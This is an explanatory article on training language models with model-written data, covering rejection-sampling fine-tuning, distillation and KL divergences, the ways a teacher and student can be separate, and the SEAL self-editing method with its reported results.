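# Self-generated training data and the separation of teacher and student in language model training

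## Training a language model on text that a model wrote

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of mostly human writing, then on smaller, chosen sets of examples. Language models now write many of those later examples. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. Stanford Alpaca, an early collection from 2023, held about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, held about 10 billion.

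Training a language model on model-written text involves a generator, which writes the text, and a learner, whose weights (its adjustable numbers) change as it trains on that text. The generator and learner can be the same model, two copies of one model, or two unrelated models.

### Next-token prediction and fine-tuning

Given a prompt $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is therefore a product of the probabilities at each step, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$:

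$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training compares these predictions with a real text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way to reduce the loss.

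Supervised fine-tuning applies this loss to a set $D$ of prompts paired with answers worth copying:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples in $D$. The formula is the same whether a person, a larger model, or the learner itself wrote $y$.

Experiments in this field often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* as a less resource-intensive alternative to changing every weight. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

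### Rewards and the policy gradient

Fine-tuning needs a good answer to copy, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model writes an answer, a reward function $r(x,y)$ scores it (1 for correct and 0 for wrong, say), and training tries to raise the average reward, $J(\theta)$. The obstacle is that the scorer may be a few lines of code comparing two numbers, and nobody can take a gradient through that. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ gets round the problem, because it leaves the reward as a plain multiplier:

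$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim p_\theta} \big( r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big)$$

This is the policy gradient (a "policy" is a model that chooses actions). The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable, the same direction as fine-tuning on $y$. The reward only sets the size of the step, so reinforcement learning in this basic form is fine-tuning on the model's own samples, each weighted by its score. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits the method, REINFORCE, to Williams (1992) and notes the usual refinement of subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, so that below-average answers get a negative weight and become less likely.

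GRPO, now the most common reinforcement learning method for training models to reason, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as a baseline. It subtracts this mean from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards to get the answer's weight in the update. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

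### Filtered self-training

A cruder method discards the bad samples. Suppose a model answers the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" sixteen times and gets 408 in three of them. A checker that has the right answer keeps those three attempts and discards the other thirteen. The model is then fine-tuned on the three worked solutions, along with the solutions that passed the check on a few thousand other problems. The improved model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

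This is called rejection sampling, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods for training on preferences, where a trained reward model often does the checking. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats it as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward.

Filtered fine-tuning is close to the policy gradient. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the thirteen failures have weight zero, so the first training step on the three successes points in the same direction as a policy-gradient step (without a baseline) computed from all sixteen samples. After that step, the policy gradient requires new samples from the changed model, while filtered fine-tuning keeps using the old ones. The methods differ more if the policy gradient uses a baseline. Subtracting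 the average reward of 3/16 would give each correct answer a weight of about +0.81 and each wrong one about −0.19, so the failures would also affect the training step.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, turned the cycle into a procedure called ReST-EM and tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models. In the generate step, the model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, or 64 to each programming problem, and an automatic check marks them right or wrong. At most 10 correct solutions per problem go into the training set, so that easy problems don't dominate it. In each round, the improve step fine-tunes the original base model on that set, rather than the model from the previous round, because this improved performance more on tasks outside the training set.

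Repeating the process helped slightly on the MATH benchmark, where PaLM 2-L, the larger model, reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On the programming problems, a second round made results worse, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted a small set of problems.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared filtered fine-tuning, which ignores failures and reuses old samples, with GRPO. Both methods used the same prompts and checker, on synthetic counting puzzles and a model of 4 billion weights. One round of filtered fine-tuning left accuracy roughly unchanged, going from 67.3% to between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the choice of puzzles. GRPO reached between 74.3% and 78.8%. On puzzles that the base model could sometimes solve, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of filtering with new samples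 each time reduced that gap by 3.2 points.

Part of the problem is that hard prompts were underrepresented in the kept data. They made up 34 of the 100 prompts in the mixed puzzle set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples. The experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and Chaudhry cites other studies in which filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples came close to GRPO.

### Distillation, with hard and soft labels

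In distillation, a student model learns from the output of another model, the teacher. With hard labels, the student trains with the ordinary fine-tuning loss on text that the teacher wrote. With soft labels, it trains to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token.

The soft version, in which one model learns from another's output probabilities, came first, for classifiers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that the probabilities a good classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a many times smaller chance of being a carrot. The label "BMW" alone omits this information. To give the small probabilities more influence in training, they raised the temperature, a number that divides the network's raw scores before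 they are turned into probabilities. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained on its own made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74.

In another test, the student's training images included no 3s. After a correction to one setting of the network, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s came from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

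Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied knowledge distillation to machine translation. In their word-level method, the student matches the teacher's distribution over the next word at every position of an existing translation. Matching the teacher's distribution over whole sentences would require summing over too many possible sentences. In their sequence-level method, the teacher instead translates the training sentences, and the student trains on the highest-scoring output for each as if it were a human translation. This approximation worked even though, for German and English, that output held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality.

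"Distillation" now has both a technical sense, matching the teacher's full distribution, and a colloquial one, training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, a distinction Lambert draws. Training on outputs (hard distillation) requires only the text, while matching the distribution (soft distillation) requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, normally, a teacher and student that split text into the same tokens.

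### Two ways to measure the distance from a teacher

Matching a distribution requires a measure of mismatch, and the standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is not symmetric. With $P$ for the teacher's probabilities and $Q$ for the student's, the forward and reverse versions are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} \qquad\quad D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_c Q(c) \log \frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

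For example, a teacher and two students might complete the sentence "The elephant is very …" from a vocabulary of three tokens. The teacher splits its probability almost evenly between two good words. Student A consistently produces one of them, while Student B produces both but also often produces nonsense.

| | big | large | purple | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
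| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

For student A, the forward divergence is 0.49 ln(0.49/0.96) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.02) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.02), which is −0.33 + 1.57 + 0 = 1.24. The only positive term comes from "large", which the teacher would write about half the time and the student hardly ever. The reverse divergence is 0.96 ln(0.96/0.49) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.49) + 0, which is about 0.58. For student B, the largest term in the reverse divergence comes from "purple", at 0.40 ln(0.40/0.02), or 1.20.

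So the two measures rank the students in opposite orders. Forward KL penalises a student for leaving out text the teacher would write, while reverse KL penalises it for writing text the teacher would not. A perfect copy of the teacher would score zero on both, but small students cannot copy their teacher perfectly, so the choice of measure matters.

Researchers have not settled whether to use forward or reverse KL. Early work used forward KL, and *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports a shift towards reverse KL for language models. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL because forward KL drives a weak student to spread probability onto text the teacher would never produce. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) derived their method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* with reverse KL but got their best results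 with forward KL.

The earlier methods also minimise forward KL implicitly. The soft-label loss $-\sum_c P(c)\log Q(c)$ equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, as Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. The entropy does not depend on the student, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence. The same holds for training on whole texts sampled from a teacher, and for filtered self-training. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives that fine-tuning on the kept samples minimises the forward KL towards the base model's own distribution with the failing answers removed, so the old model and the checker together are mathematically a teacher.

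### Whose text the student trains on

A separate choice is where the text comes from. In off-policy distillation the teacher $p_T$ writes it:

$$L_{\text{off}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim p_T} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big( p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \big)$$

With hard labels alone, the sum shrinks to the fine-tuning loss on the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at each point along it:

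$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim p_\theta} \sum_t \mathcal{D}\big( p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ can be either divergence. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, start from forward KL and also try other divergences; Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use reverse KL. Both papers treat the student's text as fixed once written, so no gradient passes through the sampling. Training on the student's text is useful because the teacher's probabilities provide guidance on how to continue after a mistake. If the student goes wrong in line three of a long calculation, the teacher's own solution can't provide that guidance because it doesn't contain the mistake.

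Lambert's lecture attributes the change from forward to reverse KL to having the student write the text instead of the teacher. This is true when training scores only the token the student sampled. When the full distributions are available, as in Agarwal and colleagues' work, either divergence can be used with text from either model.

Whether text is on-policy also depends on when it was generated. Song and Zheng define on-policy text, in the strict sense, as text generated by the current version of the student, not an earlier one. By that standard, ReST-EM, which is commonly called self-training, is off-policy from the first weight update of each round.

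### Two lineages

Self-training and distillation are both older than language models. In self-training, a classifier is trained on labelled examples, labels new ones, and is then trained on the result. *Decision making via semi-supervised machine learning techniques* (2016) dates the method to 1965 to 1970. Yarowsky applied such methods to language in 1995, and the self-assigned labels later became known as pseudo-labels. The survey *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as accepting only the labels on which the classifier's margin, a measure of its confidence, passes a threshold. That is a weaker check than comparing a sum with its answer, since a classifier can be confidently wrong. Distillation began separately, as a way to compress models. In the 2000s Rich Caruana and his collaborators trained one small model to imitate a large collection of models.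 Hinton and colleagues built on that work, followed by Kim and Rush.

The first tradition assumed that one model both labels the data and learns from it. The second assumed two models, with the larger one teaching the smaller. Neither assumption holds in general. By the second round of ReST-EM, the model that writes the data has different weights from the model that learns from it. Shenfeld and colleagues use a single model as both teacher and student, with a worked demonstration only in the teacher's context. The fine-tuning loss takes the text as given, so it does not require the writer and the learner to be the same model or different ones.

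## What it means for the generator and the learner to be separate

A generator and a learner can be separate in time, information, weights or origin, and researchers use the word "separate" for all four. Most systems have only one or two of these kinds of separation, so a finding about one "separate teacher" may not apply to another.

### Four kinds of separation

Separation in time means that the teacher or generator uses weights copied from the learner at an earlier point. Filtered self-training has this separation within each round. ReST-EM is a slightly odd case because each round's learner restarts from the base model, so from the second round on it starts with less training than its generator. The two are still one model at different times, since each round's learner becomes the next round's generator.

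The older weights can also be an average over many past versions. Shenfeld and colleagues keep teacher weights $\phi$ that trail the student's weights $\theta$ and change after each training step:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$$

This is an exponential moving average. With $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, student weights more than a hundred steps old still make up about 37% of the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this average gave better results than two simpler choices. A teacher frozen at the original weights gave stable training but a weaker student, because the teacher did not benefit from what the student learned. Using the student's current weights as the teacher made training unstable, because small random changes in the probabilities fed back into the targets and grew.

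A text and its scores can also be produced at different times. Song and Zheng point out that if a teacher re-scores an answer from a much earlier version of the student, the text is still old even though the scores are new. It may contain mistakes that the student no longer makes.

A teacher and student separated by information can share one set of weights. The teacher's prompt contains something that the student's lacks, such as the demonstration in Shenfeld and colleagues' method or the reference solution that *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives as an example. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, Shenfeld and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model solved 100% of the examples with a demonstration in its prompt and 42% without one.

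This kind of separation comes in degrees. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model facts from articles about events after its training data ended. The student reached 75% accuracy when the teacher's prompt contained only the article, and 89% when it also included a worked answer. More information doesn't always help, though. Song and Zheng describe a method, PAINT, that favoured hiding part of the end of the solution from the teacher. A complete solution may fit badly with a student's attempt if the student has taken a different approach.

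Separation in weights begins with two copies of a model, which are then trained separately. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SOAR, in which a teacher copy writes mathematics questions for a student copy and earns a reward when the student improves on hard problems. Training either copy leaves the other's weights unchanged.

Separation in time differs from separation in weights in where the teacher's next weights come from. Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher gets them from the student (separation in time), while SOAR's teacher gets them from its own training (separation in weights).

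Models are separate in origin when their histories differ before this training starts. That history includes the random initial weights, the training text and its order, and the model's size and architecture. Two models may share some of these factors and not others. Tang and colleagues used families of small models in which the factors can be varied one at a time. They found that a published set of models supposed to have different initial weights actually had the same ones, so they had to retrain two models themselves. A model's documentation therefore isn't always enough to establish its origin, even when the model belongs to a research suite built for such comparisons.

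### Four jobs for a teacher

The word "teacher", like "separate", is used loosely. A teacher may write the tasks, write the answers or supply target probabilities. A teacher doing any of these jobs may also be trained, with the student's results as its reward.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a single model that writes its own training data, trains on it, and gets a reward if its performance improves. The table classifies SEAL and five other arrangements in their usual forms.

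| System | Kind of separation | Who writes the tasks | Who writes the answers or training text | Who supplies target probabilities | Does the teacher's reward depend on the student's result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered self-training | Time | People | An earlier version of the learner | Nobody | No |
| SEAL, learning from passages | Information | People, who supply the passages | The model itself | Nobody | Yes |
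| Self-teacher | Information, often also time | People | The student | The same model with a solution in its prompt | No |
| SOAR | Weights | The teacher | The teacher writes the answer key, the student the solutions | Nobody | Yes |
| Ordinary distillation from a larger model | Origin | People or the teacher | The teacher | The teacher, if the labels are soft | No |
| On-policy distillation | Usually origin | People | The student | The teacher | No |

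SEAL uses one model as both generator and learner, but the two roles are still separated by the information available in each. The passage is in the prompt when the model writes its training text, but not when the updated model answers questions about the passage. Zweiger and colleagues note that a separate teacher and student could instead fill the two roles, which would also separate their weights.

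In SOAR, the teacher generates tasks and their answers, and the student trains on the tasks by reinforcement learning. The student writes its own solutions, which are marked against the teacher's answers, and learns from those solutions rather than by copying the teacher's answers.

A self-teacher can still depend on another model. In Shenfeld and colleagues' work, the teacher and student came from the same model, but for chemistry questions the teacher's prompt also included demonstrations from GPT-4o. The researchers kept one GPT-4o response per question that reached the correct answer.

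Some systems combine several kinds of separation. *Teach-to-Reason* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about chest X-rays, separates the teacher from the student in weights, information and time. The two start from the same weights but train separately. The teacher's prompt also contains the correct answer and the radiology report, and a frozen snapshot of the teacher writes the reasoning used in each stage.

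The teacher in this system writes reasoning that the student never trains on. Instead, another language model compares the student's reasoning with ten examples from the teacher, and the student's share of wins refines its reward for a correct answer. If every attempt in a group earns the same basic reward, the wins can supply the whole training signal. The teacher earns its own reward by beating an earlier snapshot of itself, so Han and colleagues can train it without a student.

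### Who is the generator in on-policy distillation?

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only grades it. Song and Zheng combine the off-policy and on-policy losses in one formula, with different symbols for the writer and the teacher. Without its optional weighting term, it is:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}\, D_f\big( q(\cdot \mid s^{T}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \big)$$

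Here the context $s$ is a prompt plus the text generated so far, and $d_\mu$ is the distribution of contexts that the generator $\mu$ produces. The teacher's probabilities are $q$, $s^T$ is the teacher's version of the context, including any extra information, and $D_f$ is the chosen divergence. In the on-policy case, the generator $\mu$ is the current student.

That answer is useful for asking whether the training text resembles what the student will write after training. It is misleading for asking where a new habit came from, because the targets still come from the teacher. The student models trained by Shenfeld and colleagues sometimes began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although their prompts contained no such text. The teacher's prompt did contain one, so the phrases suited its answers, and the students learned them from its probabilities. Leaving the first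 few tokens out of the loss largely removed the problem. To find the source of a habit like this, a developer would have to examine the teacher's probabilities as well as the training text.

A text can also have more than one generator. Song and Zheng describe a method called DASD in which the student begins an answer and the teacher continues it, so it makes sense to name a generator only for each part of the text.

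### When does a copied model become separate?

Suppose an engineer copies a model, keeps one copy unchanged as the teacher and trains the other as the student. The teacher is an old snapshot of the student, so the two are separate in time. If the engineer later trains the teacher to write better exercises, they also become separate in weights. The point at which their separation matters depends on the purpose.

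Giving the teacher and student separate weights changes the gradient, so the next update can differ in direction and size even while the two models are identical. Suppose each model has a single weight, $\phi$ for the teacher and $\theta$ for the student, and the student's score after a lesson is $\phi\theta$. If both weights are 3, the score is 9. With one shared weight $w$, the score is $w^2$ and its slope at 3 is 6, because changing $w$ changes both the lesson and the student. With two weights, the slope with respect to $\phi$ is only 3. A stop-gradient, which makes the training program treat a quantity as a constant, has a similar effect without a second copy of the model.

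For knowledge, copying changes nothing by itself. Two identical models with the same prompt give the same probabilities, so the KL divergence between them is zero and so is its gradient. Training on the teacher's sampled answers doesn't help on average either, if nobody filters them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

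The first update moves the weights only because of which samples happened to be drawn. To gain something, the student needs a further difference from the teacher or another source of information, such as a checker, a solution in the teacher's prompt or different training.

In SOAR, the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, and SOAR rewards the teacher according to the student's score on real problems. After this training, the teacher's questions helped students more reliably than the base model's did. But when Sundaram and colleagues gave the trained teacher the hard test problems, it solved them no better than the base model.

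For inherited traits, the copies may never become fully separate. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention it. Tang and colleagues had teachers that preferred a particular animal write number sequences, then trained students on those sequences. When the teacher and student came from the same finished base model, the students whose preference exceeded that of every control student were a median of 35.3 percentage points above their own controls.

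Two of their other conditions come close to a version of the copying experiment in which the copies are made before any training. Pairs of Pythia models that started from the same random weights but were trained on the same text in different orders had a median difference of 6.0 points. Pairs that differed in both starting weights and text order had a median difference of 0.8. A shared starting point still seemed to matter after the models had done all of their initial training separately.

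In the OLMo models, by contrast, sharing initial weights gave no visible advantage. The median was 2.1 points for pairs with the same initial weights but different training text, and 2.5 for pairs that shared neither. Tang and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model in on-policy distillation. So although the copies will always share an origin, its effect may fade with enough different training, and it depends on the method.

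*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues for a stricter rule, that teacher and student must have the same initial weights. It claims that the teacher acts much like a random network when it writes the data, and that only a student with matching internal structures can recover the same bias from the data. Tang and colleagues found some transfer in every condition they tested, which counts against a strict requirement. The argument could still help explain why transfer through numbers was so much stronger between copies of one model. Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used small models and mostly animal preferences, so the effects may differ in size for larger models or other traits.

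### Which claims depend on which kind

Claims that a separate teacher simplifies the optimisation problem depend on the teacher and student having separate weights, or on a stop-gradient that imitates this separation. Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress without also changing the student's starting point requires the same separation or a stop-gradient. SOAR used two copies of one 3-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show whether a teacher that started from a different model would do better or worse.

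Claims that a stronger model's data help or harm a student are about separation in origin, which includes differences in size and training, so they don't apply when the teacher is a second copy of the student. Model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy over successive rounds of training on model output, mainly concerns separation in time, because each model learns from its predecessors. For traits that a student inherits from its teacher, separation in origin is the kind to report. Using a second copy of a model as its teacher, instead of the model itself, changes the gradient but keeps the shared origin.

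Claims about reduced forgetting depend partly on the teacher and student being similar models. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence from the base model in nats. It was 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations and 0.68 for the base model with a demonstration in its prompt. They argue that this closeness, together with training on the student's own text, helps the student keep its earlier abilities. The benefit they describe comes from a teacher that has information the student lacks but is otherwise similar to it. A teacher of different origin would not necessarily provide the same benefit.

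## A single model that writes its own training data and learns from it

In SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues built at MIT, a model rewrites new material and then trains on its own version, whereas developers usually fine-tune a model on the material exactly as they find it. The researchers compare this rewriting to a student taking notes, and they reward the model for rewrites that help it learn.

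### The two loops

Each task pairs a context $C$ with a test $\tau$. To teach the model facts, for instance, the context is a passage and the test is a set of questions about it with known answers. Training then has an inner loop and an outer loop:

1. The model, with weights $\theta$, reads the context and writes a self-edit, $SE$. This is a piece of training data, sometimes with settings such as the learning rate.
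2. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, which gives new weights $\theta'$.
3. The updated copy answers the test questions.
4. The result determines a reward $r$.
5. The outer loop changes the original weights $\theta$ to make self-edits with a high reward more probable.

The next round starts from the improved writer, not from the copy that studied the passage. So the outer loop is meant to teach the model how to write useful self-edits, rather than the contents of any particular passage. It tries to raise the average reward:

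$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{SE\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid C)} \big( r(SE, \tau, \theta) \big)$$

In its basic form the reward is binary:

$$r(SE,\tau,\theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if training on } SE \text{ improves the model's score on } \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the usual reinforcement learning objective with one difference, which is that $\theta$ also appears inside the reward.

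### Why old self-edits go stale

The value of a self-edit depends on the model that trains on it, whereas 408 is the right answer to "What is 17 × 24?" whichever model wrote it. A list of short facts might help an early version of the model but do little for a later version that learns better from longer explanations.

In reinforcement learning, the "state" is the situation in which a model acts, including whatever affects the reward. Zweiger and colleagues therefore define SEAL's state as the context and the model's weights, $(C,\theta)$. The model sees only $C$ when it writes, since billions of weights won't fit in a prompt.

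Scored self-edits go out of date when the model's weights change, because a reward measured with the old weights may be wrong for the new ones. The only way to check is to fine-tune and test again. In each round, the researchers had the current model write new self-edits and used that same model to measure the rewards.

Zweiger and colleagues first tried two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and the older PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the model. Both were unstable, and they don't say why. Noise is one possible cause. A passage in their data has about five questions, so one lucky answer can raise a score by 20 points. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, which amplifies chance differences between self-edits that are about equally good.

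They switched to ReST-EM, the filtered self-training method, which simply fine-tunes the model on the self-edits that worked. To justify this as a way of raising $J$, they had to deal with the $\theta$ inside the reward. The weights affect the reward twice, first by determining what the model writes and then by serving as the starting point for the inner loop. Nobody can take a gradient through the second effect here, because the reward comes from marking written answers. Zweiger and colleagues therefore apply a stop-gradient to the reward. For a batch of $K$ self-edits, where self-edit $SE_k$ belongs to context $C_k$ and has reward $r_k$, the gradient is then approximately:

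$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(SE_k \mid C_k)$$

As in other filtered self-training, the update uses only the successful self-edits. The drawback of this approximation is that the update doesn't account for how changing the weights would affect the model's ability to learn from a given self-edit.

### From a passage to answers without the passage

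For the experiments on facts, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, and SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions. Zweiger and colleagues have used a passage about the Apollo mission to explain the task. Suppose it contains the sentence "Michael Collins orbited the Moon while Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on its surface." The prompt asks the model to list the implications of the passage, and it might write:

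- Michael Collins did not walk on the Moon during this mission.
- Two of the three astronauts walked on the Moon.
- The astronaut who stayed in lunar orbit was Michael Collins.

The last line may be the most useful, because it trains the model to produce the name after the description. Answering a question such as "Who stayed in orbit?" requires that order, but the original sentence puts the name first.

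The model writes five such lists for each passage. For each list, the training program treats every line as a separate training text, adds the original passage, and trains a LoRA correction for ten passes over these texts. The updated model then answers the questions without seeing the passage. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Because fine-tuning results vary by chance, the researchers repeated this three times for each list and averaged the scores.

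Suppose the five lists score 40%, 60%, 40%, 80% and 20%. In this experiment the researchers kept only the best list for each passage, rather than every list that helped, so the list that scored 80% would go into the next training set. They did this for 50 passages, then fine-tuned the model to produce the best list for each passage when given that passage and the prompt. They ran two rounds of this process.

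SEAL doesn't completely avoid stale rewards. It fine-tunes on ten lists at a time and goes through the 50 lists twice, so each round has ten weight updates. The last update uses rewards from the model as it was nine updates earlier.

### Results on new passages

In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Zweiger and colleagues tested the result on 200 passages held out of training, with 974 questions in total. In one condition, they updated a fresh copy of the model for each passage. In the other, they trained a single copy on the text for all 200 passages, with five self-edits per passage. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly without seeing the passage.

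| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own lists, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own lists, after two rounds (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model already knew or could guess about a third of the answers, and training on the passage alone hardly changed that. Training on its own lists as well as the passage helped, even before the outer loop. The outer loop then added 7.3 points in the single-passage condition and 2.8 points in the other. The researchers had rewarded the model only for lists that worked one passage at a time, so the second gain suggests what it learned wasn't limited to that case. More rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements.

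The comparison with GPT-4.1 is less clear. With one passage, SEAL led by 0.7 points, or about seven of 974 questions, which is too few to say which is better. Whether the stronger model's data beat the learner's own data depended on how many passages the learner had to absorb at once. GPT-4.1's lists were 6.6 points better than the lists Qwen wrote before SEAL training when there was one passage, but 1.6 points worse when there were 200. Zweiger and colleagues don't explain the change.

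SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 may also depend on the version of the paper. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, a secondary summary from October 2025, gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data with 200 passages. These figures seem to come from a revision of the paper, which Zweiger and colleagues published at NeurIPS later in 2025. If they are right, both methods do much better than the first version reported, and SEAL no longer leads. The evidence that SEAL's data beats GPT-4.1's is therefore weaker than the evidence that the outer loop improves the model's own data.

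The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues tried five prompts in the single-passage condition:

| What the prompt asks for | Before the outer loop | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| The passage rewritten in a few ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
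| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points, a larger gain than two rounds of reinforcement learning produced with the original prompt. Zweiger and colleagues tried longer lists because they had noticed, in one example, that the outer loop made the model's lists much longer. Some of SEAL's gain in the main results therefore probably came from length. Length doesn't explain all of it, since the outer loop also helped with every other prompt, although it added only 2.5 points for the long list. The main comparison also gave GPT-4.1 only the original prompt, so its 46.3% may not be the best it could do.

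### Choosing settings for visual puzzles

The second experiment used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Here the self-edit is a short form instead of prose. The model makes four yes-or-no choices about how to create extra examples, using methods such as rotating or resizing the grids. It also chooses the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether the loss covers all tokens or only the output grid.

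The researchers used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with no special training on ARC. For each of 11 training puzzles it wrote 15 self-edits, and they kept the ones that led to a correct solution within 375 training steps. After fine-tuning on these, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles:

- Shown only the examples in its prompt, without any weight update, the model solved 0%.
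- With self-edits from before the outer loop, 20% of attempts succeeded.
- With self-edits from after the outer loop, 72.5% succeeded.
- With the best settings that people had found by hand, the model solved 100%.

These percentages come from very few puzzles. The model wrote five self-edits for each of the eight new puzzles, 40 in total, so the improvement from 20% to 72.5% is from 8 successes to 29. The five attempts at each puzzle are also hardly independent. The researchers had selected puzzles that this model could solve with good settings, so the 100% is nearly guaranteed.

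The experiment doesn't show that the model adapts its settings to each puzzle. The hand-made settings were the same for every puzzle, which Zweiger and colleagues say is why they didn't need a large training set. The model may have learned one good configuration and repeated it. That would still be useful, but it would be closer to an automatic search for settings than to working out how to study a particular problem.

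### Time, tests and forgetting

SEAL's rewards take a lot of computation. A program can mark a mathematics answer almost instantly by comparing two numbers, but each SEAL reward requires fine-tuning a model and then testing it, which took 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit. The experiment on facts used 50 passages with five lists each and three repetitions, for a total of 750 fine-tuning runs per round. Each round took about six hours on two H100s (high-end AI chips), even though the model was small by current standards.

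The method also needs a test for every context. SQuAD comes with questions, but most documents don't, so the outer loop can't train on ordinary text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest having the model write its own questions while the passage is still in its prompt, but the quality of those questions would then limit the quality of the reward.

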